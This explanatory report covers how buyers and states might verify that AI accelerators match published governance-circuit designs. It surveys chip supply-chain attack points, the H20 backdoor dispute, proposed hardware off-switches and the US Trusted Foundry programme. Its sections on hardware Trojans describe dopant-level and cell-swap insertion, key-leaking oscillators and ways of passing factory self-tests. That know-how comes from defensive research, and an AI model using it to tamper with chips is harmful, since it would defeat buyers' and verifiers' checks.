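# Trusted foundries, split manufacturing, logic locking and chip inspection as ways to verify AI accelerators

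## How a chip is made and where it can be altered

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its maker can build in a governance circuit, which is meant to report on the chip's use or limit it, such as a usage log or a licence check. The maker can also release the circuit's source code, its layout (the geometric drawing of the chip's layers), or both, and this release is called the published design. The verifier is a foreign state, a company buying the chips, or a body acting for either, that wants to confirm that the chips it receives contain the circuit as published and nothing that defeats it.

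Confirming what is in a chip is hard because the design changes form several times and passes through many companies during production, and the buyer receives a sealed package containing billions of transistors. Engineers have four main ways to respond. They can use a factory accredited by the US Defense Department, divide the manufacturing between two factories, lock the logic with a secret key, or inspect the finished part with infrared light or an electron microscope. The first three were originally meant to protect a designer or a government customer from the factory, which is a slightly different problem from the verifier's.

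### From source code to layout

Engineers first describe a chip's logic as source code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which specifies the values the chip stores and how each is computed from the others. Few companies write all of this code themselves. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains for secure hardware, gives memory controllers and clock designs as examples of blocks that companies license from outside suppliers, often on terms that forbid publication. An employee of the design company could add a malicious function directly to the code, and a supplier could hide one in a licensed block, though the supplier can affect only the parts of the design that its own files touch.

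Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. The foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) usually supplies this library, or licenses another firm to supply it, as part of its process design kit. The kit contains the confidential rules and cell drawings for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits.

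An attacker could also alter the chip through the software that translates the design. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, point out that a few extra lines in a design tool of several million lines could easily escape notice. Examining the resulting netlist may not reveal the change either. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, planted Trojan-like patterns in netlists of industrial size, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The public test circuits for such detectors are much smaller, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector would work on an AI accelerator.

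In the last design step, a program places every gate on a grid and routes the wires between them. The output is the layout, usually a file in the GDSII format. Some companies do this work themselves, while others send their source code or netlist to an outside design house. The design house may also add scan chains, which are test wiring that links the chip's storage elements so that a tester can shift values in and read results out. A design house that receives source code has the design in its most readable form and can edit it freely.

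### Masks, transistors and wiring

Most chip companies own no factory, so they send their layouts to a foundry. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of $15–20 billion for a 3 nm plant and reports that only three companies could then manufacture at the 10 and 7 nm nodes. Foundry staff prepare the layout file, and the foundry or a specialist mask house turns it into a mask set. These are the patterned plates from which the foundry prints every layer, so all chips made from one mask set share the same layout.

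Manufacturing has two halves. In the front end of line, the foundry makes the transistors in the silicon surface. It implants traces of other elements in chosen regions, a step known as doping, which decides whether a region conducts by negative or by positive charge. In the back end of line, it stacks layers of metal wiring above the transistors, with insulation between the layers and small vertical connections, called vias, through it. (Designers also call the writing of source code "front-end design", which is a different thing.)

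A foundry insider can edit the layout file before the masks are made, alter a mask, or change the doping. In the scenario that Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examine in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, one person with access to the files can carry out the attack, possibly an outsider who has broken into the foundry's submission portal. Dubrova and colleagues add that a change at this stage may affect every chip or only selected ones. They also note that manufacturers are commonly free to add redundant circuitry to raise the share of working chips, so an unexplained circuit does not by itself prove bad intent.

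According to Flashbots, as many as ten parties may get access to the chip during testing, packaging and delivery. None of them can easily rewrite circuits already in silicon, but a packager can add something beside the chip, and a distributor can swap genuine parts for altered ones. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's federal agency for innovation in cybersecurity, outlines an attack involving several companies. An insider at the design company reveals what the chip is for, the design house adds a circuit that halts the processor on a radio signal, the packager mounts the antenna, and an employee of the customer installs the part in the intended aircraft.

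The same study scores each point of entry for effort and impact. The effort score rises with how much of the design the attacker must first figure out, and halves if the work happens outside the design owner's control. The impact score doubles for an outside location and doubles again if the attacker has direct access to the design.

| Point of entry | Possible change | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
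| Employee of the design company, source code | Writes in a malicious function | 1 | 2 |
| Employee of an outside design house, source code | Writes in a malicious function | 0.5 | 4 |
| Tampered software at an outside design house, netlist | Inserts one automatically | 1 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, layout | Edits the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, silicon | Changes the doping of existing transistors | 2 | 4 |
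| Packager's employee, finished chip | Adds parts such as an antenna | 2 | 2 |
| Reseller's employee, packaged chip | Swaps in altered chips | 2.5 | 2 |

These are judgements, not based on attack data. The formula also counts distrust of a location in both columns, so outside parties were certain to score worst. The order of effort among the outside parties is more informative, and it follows the form of the design, from readable text to sealed silicon.

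### Triggers, effects and the limits of factory testing

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. It typically has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is circuitry that activates the Trojan when some event occurs, such as a particular input value, a counter reaching its limit, a certain temperature or a radio signal. The payload is the resulting effect, such as leaking a secret, disabling the chip or giving a user privileges they should not have. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always on.

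An attacker who wants a Trojan to target a particular function must first find that function in the design. Sisejkovic and colleagues classify Trojans mainly by whether they require this understanding, since a Trojan that doesn't can go in anywhere but does unpredictable damage. Publishing a design gives the verifier something to compare the chip with, but it also saves a hostile foundry much of the work of finding its target.

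Every foundry tests its chips for accidental defects. Software generates test patterns from the netlist so that each of a standard set of faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a signal that arrives late, will show up at an output. A Trojan added at the foundry is not in that netlist, so the software generates no patterns to detect it. The attacker can also choose a trigger that testing will almost never hit. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A trigger that requires a sequence of values would be even harder to find.

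Self-tests inside the chip can also miss tampering. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, attacked a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. By freezing most of the storage elements behind its output, they could cut the unpredictability of a 128-bit number to 32 bits, about four billion possibilities. The altered generator still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness. At power-up, the design also checks itself by feeding in a known sequence and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. Because the attacker knows the sequence, they can search for frozen values that give the right checksum, which Dubrova and colleagues estimate would take about two billion simulated trials on average. They propose programming a secret key into the chip after manufacture so that the foundry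 cannot predict the test patterns. This prevents the attack, provided the foundry has not tampered with the test circuit itself.

Another approach is to measure a chip's power use or timing and compare it with that of a "golden" chip, one known to be clean. Clean chips also differ slightly from one another, and this variation hides small Trojans. Becker and colleagues put the detection limit at Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. If that ratio held for a chip of ten billion transistors, a Trojan of a million transistors would be barely detectable.

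### Added circuits, substituted cells and altered doping

**Added circuits.** The attacker can put new gates into the gaps that every layout has. Trippel and colleagues report that cells usually occupy 60 to 80 per cent of the transistor layer, because the wires need room. The attacker must find a gap, connect the new gates to each other, and run a wire to the target signal or right beside it.

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, inserted Trojans into a finished chip layout and tested them on the fabricated chip. They assumed the attacker was a rogue foundry employee who has only the finished layout and can recognise an encryption circuit in it. From the layout they recovered the netlist and estimated the clock speed. They then replaced filler cells with a Trojan using the engineering change order, a standard function of commercial design software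 meant for late bug fixes. When the encryption circuit goes idle after a job, the Trojan switches on a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Two bits of the secret key at a time set the oscillator to one of four speeds, and anyone measuring the chip's power draw can work out the bits. They put Trojans in four encryption circuits on a 65 nm test chip, and the attack worked on every sample they tested. They report that the whole job takes little more than an hour, but they were attacking a small test design of their own, and finding the right spot in an AI accelerator could take far longer.

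An added circuit can be very small. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a Trojan that takes up two cells and gives an ordinary user supervisor privileges on a processor. Its trigger uses a capacitor in place of the hundreds of gates that a digital counter would need. The Trojan still adds shapes to the layout, so an inspector with good images of the chip and the true layout could find it.

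**Substituted cells or wires.** An attacker can replace a standard cell with another of the same width from the same library, or reroute a connection, without filling any empty space on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues compared cells with different functions in published electron-microscope images of chips at four nodes, from 90 down to 28 nm. At every node they found pairs that looked the same from the back of the chip, mostly a gate and its logical opposite. They used such swaps to build a backdoor in Ibex, a small open-source processor core, that gives an attacker higher privileges. In 2019 Trippel and colleagues knew of no substitution Trojan that was both stealthy and controllable, but the Ibex backdoor appears to be one. Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to the images they had. The paired cells have different layouts, so better or differently prepared images might distinguish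 some of them. Measured detection rates for swapped cells depend heavily on the node.

An attacker can alter a chip by changing only its doping masks, so that the metal, the gate lines and the outlines of the transistors all still match the original layout. Becker and colleagues explain this with an inverter, the gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. One of its two transistors can connect the output to the supply voltage (a 1), and the other can connect it to ground (a 0). If the upper transistor is given the wrong dopant, it connects the output to the supply permanently. If one contact of the lower transistor is also given the wrong dopant, that transistor can no longer connect the output to ground. The gate then outputs a 1 whatever its input.

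Altered doping is the hardest of these changes to see, though Becker and colleagues overstated the point when they described it as close to invisible. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, took a chip that uses altered doping to hide its design and removed its layers down to the contacts, the points where the wiring meets the transistors. Under an electron microscope, regions with different doping differed in brightness because they hold charge differently, and the team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. This took up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer needs. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) likewise treats the technique as slow once a chip has millions of transistors, and an AI accelerator has billions. Inspectors can therefore see changes of doping, but will miss them if they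 image only the wiring. *CRESS* (2026), a scheme for scoring such attacks, still incorrectly describes these changes as undetectable by electron microscopy.

### The record of real cases

As of the most recent survey cited here, no one had publicly confirmed a foundry-inserted Trojan in a chip on the market. Becker and colleagues knew of no reported hardware Trojan of any kind in 2014, and Sisejkovic and colleagues still knew of no confirmed one in January 2023.

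The best known allegation of chip tampering concerns a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an incoming airstrike. Some commentators blamed Trojans in its chips, but Sisejkovic and colleagues treat this as speculation. Dubrova and colleagues mention unconfirmed claims that certain PCs contained circuits for remote access. They also mention suspicions of backdoors in processors' random number generators, which they call a conspiracy theory. A better documented case involves fraud. In 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them destined for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control. The case shows how far fake chips can get through the supply chain, but it did not involve circuits altered at a foundry.

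It is debatable how reassuring the lack of recorded cases is. Hardly anyone takes finished chips apart to look for Trojans, and Sisejkovic and colleagues doubt that a company that found one would announce it. But the laboratory work proves only that a capable insider could insert one. It doesn't show how often anyone has wanted to, given that software attacks are usually cheaper and easier to deny.

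### Three parties with different suspicions

Most researchers take the perspective of a designer who distrusts the foundry. Trippel and colleagues treat every stage except manufacturing as trustworthy, and Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is free of tampering when it leaves the design company. Such a designer has the source code, netlist and layout, so it knows exactly what the chip should contain and only needs to check whether the foundry built that.

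A government customer that distrusts foreign factories has a related worry on a larger scale. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, publicly raised concerns that American forces depended on chips from abroad. Such a customer is usually on good terms with the designer, often a domestic contractor, and can hope to see the design files, but it worries about where the factory is and who works there.

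A buyer who trusts neither the designer nor the foundry is much worse off, and a verifier is in this position with a foreign AI accelerator. According to Flashbots, such a buyer currently just has to trust that the designer has added no logic to leak secrets and that the foundry has built what the designer sent. Sisejkovic and colleagues leave this case out of their study and assume that the design owner is honest. Without that assumption, their scoring would put the design company's source code level with the outside design house's, at the lowest effort and highest impact in the table. A Trojan that the designer wrote into the source code is also in the netlist, the layout and the masks, so the chip will match its layout and comparing the two will not reveal it.

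## What a foreign state or buyer would need to check on an AI accelerator

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 the Chinese government was in roughly this position with the H20, an accelerator that the American company Nvidia had slowed down to meet US export limits. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a device from outside. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.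 It did not name the experts or point to any circuit in the H20.

Nvidia denied the charge at once. A spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In early August, Nvidia published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which is mostly an argument about policy. Nvidia contends that a built-in shut-off would be a permanent flaw for hostile actors to find. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 with a built-in route for government access, and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia also writes that good security needs independent validation, but it names nobody who had validated the H20 and offers no design files, so people who already doubted the company had no new reason to believe it.

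Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese opinion had already soured on the chip after American officials publicly described it as fourth-rate, so fear of backdoors does not fully explain the notices. But a government that wanted to check the chip for backdoors had no obvious way to do so, because it could not see Nvidia's design or easily inspect the inside of the chip.

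### The American bills on chip location

The plans that worried the regulator were real. In May 2025 eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require makers of AI chips to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips himself, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. He added that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The Chinese regulator may well have had these remarks in mind.

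The bill became milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* finds no language in a draft suggesting mandatory kill switches and notes a ban on features that could disable a chip without due process. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits at the customer's site. A company could therefore comply without changing the chip's circuitry, so a foreign buyer could not tell from the law what is in the chip.

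The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, however, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

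On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider export-control programme that requires "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips to US export inspectors, and that Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. An open-source program on the server collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine.

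That same week, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The package was not yet law in early December, when Eastland reported the agreement in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

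None of this proves the Chinese regulator right. In 2025 Nvidia defended software that users know about and consent to, and users do know about Fleet Intelligence, although some can no longer decline it. The episode does show that states already want to check accelerators, and that they may want opposite things. China wanted to confirm that a chip contained no means of tracking it or shutting it down, whereas a state that relies on an agreement to limit AI training would want to confirm that its rival's chips contain such a means and that it works.

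### Three governance circuits

Researchers have proposed hardware that would do much more than report a location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could read everything that enters or leaves the chip and some of the chip's internal state. It could also encrypt and sign data, so that an outsider could tell that a statement came from that device.

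Suppose a company has promised to train no model with more than a certain amount of computation. The guarantee processors in its data centre would each count the computation passing through them, combine their counts, and sign a statement that the total was under the limit, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The processors could also enforce a rule, for instance by refusing to continue a large training run without a valid licence. Either the owner alone or a group of states could hold the power to change the rules.

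Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, because rival states would not trust it otherwise. So far they have published only a description of what the device should do and the problems that remain. A verifier therefore has no finished source code or layout to compare with a chip. They expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a much simpler circuit, repeated thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. The block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number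 with a private key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key permanently wired into the circuit and, if it is valid, adds to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and at zero the block stops working, which makes the chip's calculations wrong.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie rounds the total for each block to 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. An engineer could write the source code from his flow charts, gate counts and references to published circuits for the main parts, but the paper is a proposal and not a released design.

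Chip companies already build the third circuit, called a root of trust. This small block starts before the rest of the chip and checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and later signs a report containing that hash. An outsider can compare the reported hash with the hash of the published firmware. The block does not count computation or require a licence, so it is a governance circuit only in the sense that it reports on the chip, but more ambitious governance circuits would probably depend on it.

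Caliptra is an open root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together for data-centre chips. Anyone can download the source code of its circuits and firmware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists it among the open projects that an internationally trusted design could use directly. Of the three circuits, it has by far the most complete published design, but only the source code is public. Each chip company that adopts Caliptra makes its own layout with its own foundry's cells, and connects the block to its own memory and fuses.

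### Five claims behind "the chip matches the published design"

A maker who tells a verifier that a chip matches its published design is really making four claims, and publishing the design leaves a fifth one open:

1. The source code does what the maker says it does.
2. The layout follows from the source code.
3. The silicon follows from the layout.
4. Every delivered unit is the same.
5. Nothing elsewhere on the chip bypasses the governance circuit.

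A state can check that the source code does what the maker says by reading and simulating it and, for small circuits, by mathematical proof. This doesn't require a chip, and the state can use its own experts. Aarne and Petrie consider the logic of a guarantee processor relatively easy to verify after the fact, and much easier than its physical defences. They still worry that a skilled designer could hide flaws in a design that is open to inspection. People have long suspected the NSA of planting weaknesses in two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and the US standards agency withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG over this suspicion in 2014. Aarne and Petrie propose that the designers justify every choice to reviewers from all sides, or that rival states design the circuit together from the start. A team can also study a circuit of 9,000 gates far more thoroughly than a whole accelerator.

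The layout is harder for an outsider. Design software makes a great many choices when it turns source code into gates and wires, so two honest companies starting from Caliptra's code would end up with different layouts. The verifier needs the particular layout that went to the foundry, along with the library of cells behind it, and companies treat both as confidential. Petrie suggests giving the security blocks several different layouts on the same chip, so that no single weakness affects them all. That may be good for security, but it gives the verifier several layouts to check where there was one. (Engineers can compare a layout with its source code, by methods that belong with electron-microscope inspection.)

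Someone has to inspect or measure the silicon to confirm that it matches the layout. Most research on hardware Trojans addresses only this question, but a match means little to a verifier if the maker supplied a doctored layout.

A verifier needs to check the claim that every unit is the same. Chips from one mask set share a layout, but a foundry may use more than one mask set over a product's life, and someone can alter or swap individual chips later. Genuine units also differ from one another, because the factory stores a unique identity or key in each chip and often switches off faulty areas. The verifier therefore has to define "the same" in advance as the same layout, with settings that fall within an agreed range.

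The fifth claim is about the rest of the chip. Even a flawless security block is useless if the accelerator can do its arithmetic along a path that no block controls. Petrie therefore calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that every path for computation and data passes through several blocks. That audit requires the layout of the entire accelerator. Publishing a block's full design would reveal only a tiny part of the chip, because an H100 has two million times as many transistors as one block.

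A guarantee processor on a separate chip would make this somewhat easier. A verifier could inspect it without seeing the accelerator's layout, and could check from the relatively coarse wiring between the two chips that all traffic passes through it. But the guarantee processor also relies on circuits in the accelerator for readings of the accelerator's internal state, so the verifier would have to trust or inspect those circuits too.

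China's question about the H20 was entirely of this fifth kind. The regulator wanted to know whether the chip contained an unpublished tracking circuit. With no published circuit to use for comparison, an inspector would have to account for every circuit in the chip. The inspector would also need a definition of a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points out that accelerators already transmit extensive readings of temperature and power use, and that adding location would take little technical change. An inspector might find only ordinary maintenance circuits and still be unable to rule out their use for tracking.

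### Correct silicon and changeable firmware

Even if all five claims hold for the silicon, the chip's behaviour may still depend on firmware, which its maker can replace at any time. The guarantee processor is designed to use firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might have to install one about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrives. This lets states repair flaws and revise rules, but it also means that a verifier who has examined the device knows only part of what it will do after the next update.

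The verifier needs the source code of each firmware version, a way to confirm that the installed file was built from that code, and a signed report from a root of trust that the chip is running that file. The signed hash in that report is good evidence about the firmware only if the circuit that computed and signed it matches its published design, so the verifier also needs to check the silicon.

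Petrie's security blocks involve the opposite trade-off. Their rules are in fixed logic and the public key is part of the circuit, so a verifier who has confirmed the silicon knows nearly everything about how a block will behave. However, fixing a mistake in a block requires making new chips.

### What a current accelerator consists of

An inspector also has to examine the physical chip. Nvidia's H100, from the same generation as the H20, is a useful example. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H100's main die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, on 4N, a version of its 5 nm process adapted for Nvidia. The die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and holds 80 billion transistors, or nearly 100 million per square millimetre. At that density, one of Petrie's security blocks would be about 0.02 millimetres on a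 side, narrower than a human hair, and a Trojan of a few cells would be far smaller.

The package holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the main die, five of them active in the standard 80-gigabyte version. Each stack comes from a memory company, not TSMC, and consists of several memory dies on top of a base die with its own logic. A thin sheet of silicon underneath, called an interposer, carries the wiring between the memory and the main die. A claim about "the chip" can therefore mean the main die alone or everything in the package. The difference matters when checking for bypasses, because data passes through all of these parts.

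Newer products are larger. Blackwell, the next generation, joins two dies of about the maximum size so that they work as one. It has 208 billion transistors and up to eight memory stacks. Vera Rubin, which Nvidia now sells, uses TSMC's 3 nm generation, which has smaller features.

The packaging determines which side of the silicon an inspector can reach. The main die lies face down, with its wiring towards the circuit board and the plain back of the silicon up. On the H100, the cooler presses directly on that back surface. Other processors have a metal lid glued over the dies, which an inspector would have to remove first. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues want would add another obstacle, because it is meant to erase the device's secret keys when anyone opens it. An inspector could examine the parts before assembly, or open a finished device and accept that it will never go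 back into service.

### Tests for judging a method

Every method of protecting or inspecting chips requires the verifier to trust somebody, who may be the designer, the foundry, the supplier of the cell library, or the laboratory that images the chip. A method that replaces trust in a foreign foundry with trust in the US government may be useful to an American agency and worthless to a Chinese one. If the only available reference layout comes from the maker, the verifier must also trust the maker that the layout is accurate, even if the images of the chip are excellent.

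A state or buyer also needs to match each method to the claim it supports. Good images of a chip can show that the silicon matches the layout, but not whether the source code contains hidden functions. How strongly a method supports a claim depends partly on its false negative rate, the share of altered circuits that it passes as correct. A method that reliably finds a thousand added gates may miss a single swapped cell.

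The verifier also needs to know which chips a result applies to. Some methods destroy the part they examine, so the verifier has to use those samples to draw conclusions about the chips in use. Researchers have also run most of their experiments on small or older chips, and a success at 28 nm does not establish that the same equipment can resolve the features of a 4 nm accelerator or inspect its billions of transistors in a reasonable time.

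The last test is cost, which includes laboratory time, destroyed accelerators and the maker's loss from disclosing its design. The first two can at least be estimated. The third is harder to estimate, because a company that hands over the full layout of its best product has shown a rival state how to build it.

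## The US Trusted Foundry accreditation

A buyer can vet the companies that make chips instead of inspecting the chips themselves. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has done this since 2004 through its Trusted Foundry programme. Officials examine a company's people, premises and procedures, and the department accredits the company if it passes. Military projects must order the custom chips for their important systems from accredited companies.

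### Fields and categories

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Defense Department agency in California, grants the accreditations. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists eight kinds of work that the agency accredits. Five are design, mask making, fabrication at a foundry, packaging and testing. The sixth is post-processing, which means extra manufacturing steps on finished wafers, the discs of silicon on which a foundry prints its chips. The last two are the commercial services of brokers, who order chips on a customer's behalf, and aggregators, who combine several customers' designs into one production run. Aggregation helps because government orders are usually small.

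DMEA accredits a company only for particular activities. Its certificate for the defence contractor BAE Systems Electronic Systems, *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), covers design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing, but not masks or fabrication. A project that wants a trusted chip therefore needs an accredited supplier at every stage. Many accredited companies also run ordinary commercial production, and customers have to ask explicitly for the trusted kind. So a buyer can't tell from the plant's name alone whether a chip went through the trusted process.

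Each certificate also gives a category. The highest is 1A, which requires the most stringent protection measures, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation*. The number refers to Mission Assurance Category 1, which an older Defense Department instruction gave to the systems most important to military operations. The letter seems to depend on secrecy. Sandia, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has a 1A foundry that may make both classified and unclassified chips, whereas in 2016 a California broker held Category 1B for unclassified chips only. The category does not depend on how advanced the chips are. Sandia's accredited process had a feature size of 0.35 micrometres, which is decades old but suits chips that must survive radiation.

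### What the examiners look at

NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a slide deck from a defence industry conference, lists what a supplier must have, beginning with security clearances for the site and its staff. Another Defense Department agency grants these at DMEA's request, and a US site clearance normally involves a review of whether foreign owners could control or influence the company. A foreign-owned company can still be accredited, and one was the programme's main foundry for years.

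The supplier also needs a chain-of-custody plan, with records of who held the design files, masks and chips at each step. It must control its manufacturing process, track which version of each file it used, and accept internal and external audits. DMEA reviews every accreditation once a year, and BAE's certificate came up for renewal after two years.

These measures would make some of the known attacks harder. Perez and Pagliarini's attacker, for instance, was a rogue foundry employee. An accredited foundry vets its employees, and its version records might reveal an unexplained edit to a layout. But vetting only lowers the odds that an insider turns hostile, and version records are reliable only if the people and software that keep them are. None of the measures requires anyone to open a finished chip and compare it with its layout.

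The resulting paperwork is about the supplier. In BAE's certificate, DMEA expresses the Defense Department's confidence in the company's ability to deliver trusted goods and services "to end users within the United States Government". The certificate lists the company's name, fields, category and two dates, but doesn't identify a chip, layout or mask set. To trace a particular batch, a customer has to rely on chain-of-custody records that the supplier writes and the auditors check.

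### When the rules require an accredited supplier

The requirement comes from Defense Department Instruction 5200.44, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), applies to national security systems, systems where a breach would have a high impact, and others that officials judge critical to military or intelligence missions. For these systems, projects must buy custom-designed, custom-made chips and chips tailored to a specific military use from a DMEA-accredited supplier that uses its accredited processes.

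The instruction allows one exception. If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned can approve another source after weighing the risks, taking into account what US intelligence knows about the supplier and what testing can reveal about the part.

The accreditation rule doesn't cover off-the-shelf chips, which make up most of what the military uses. The Department of Defense's presentation *DoD Trusted Microelectronics* (2014) says that weapons programmes "lack visibility" into most of the microelectronics in their systems. It recommends that they identify their most important functions, because a policy covering only custom chips would miss many critical parts. Under the current instruction, off-the-shelf parts in critical roles don't have to come from an accredited factory, but they still need some protection, such as supplier checks and testing.

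AI accelerators from Nvidia and AMD are off-the-shelf products, so the Pentagon can buy them from unaccredited suppliers. The rule would apply if the Pentagon commissioned its own accelerator, but the Pentagon would probably need the exception because the accredited foundries could not make a competitive one.

The instruction aims for assurance, which the Department of Defense defines as a level of confidence that a system, including its hardware, will "function as intended, and only as intended". A verifier wants much the same thing from an accelerator, but the department decides what was intended and how much confidence is enough.

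### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The programme has always depended on very few advanced factories. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, 2025). Guidance followed in January 2004. Its central rule, quoted on a page from the Pentagon's training university, required the most important systems to use only trusted foundries for their custom chips (DAU, *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, 2011). The Pentagon and the NSA set up the programme that year, and the NSA created an office to run the contracts.

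At first, IBM was the only trusted foundry. Mak (2015), a director at the Government Accountability Office, told Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that IBM was the only US-based company that could supply the advanced chips the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies needed. IBM's first contract ran for ten years. A second was to run from 2014 to 2023, but the government had to renew it every year.

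In 2006 the Pentagon opened the programme to companies with older technology, and DMEA finalised its criteria for accrediting them. By August 2014 there were 64 suppliers, but only 16, including IBM, could fabricate chips. Industry officials told the auditors that customers made little use of the others because they lacked the right technology. The programme's idea of an advanced chip was also out of date. In testimony, Mak counted anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge, although commercial foundries were by then selling 14 nm chips.

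In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based but foreign-owned company, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. Mak told Congress that there was no near-term alternative to these factories and that the Pentagon had put itself in this position. The Pentagon's strategy addressed the risks of chip tampering and design theft, but not the risk of relying on a single supplier. The Defense Science Board had called for urgent action ten years earlier. In opening remarks at a U.S. House hearing, a speaker questioned whether the strategy was working even then. *TSFA Exec Summary*, a separate study by the Potomac Institute, found that the Pentagon had no plan for losing access to these parts.

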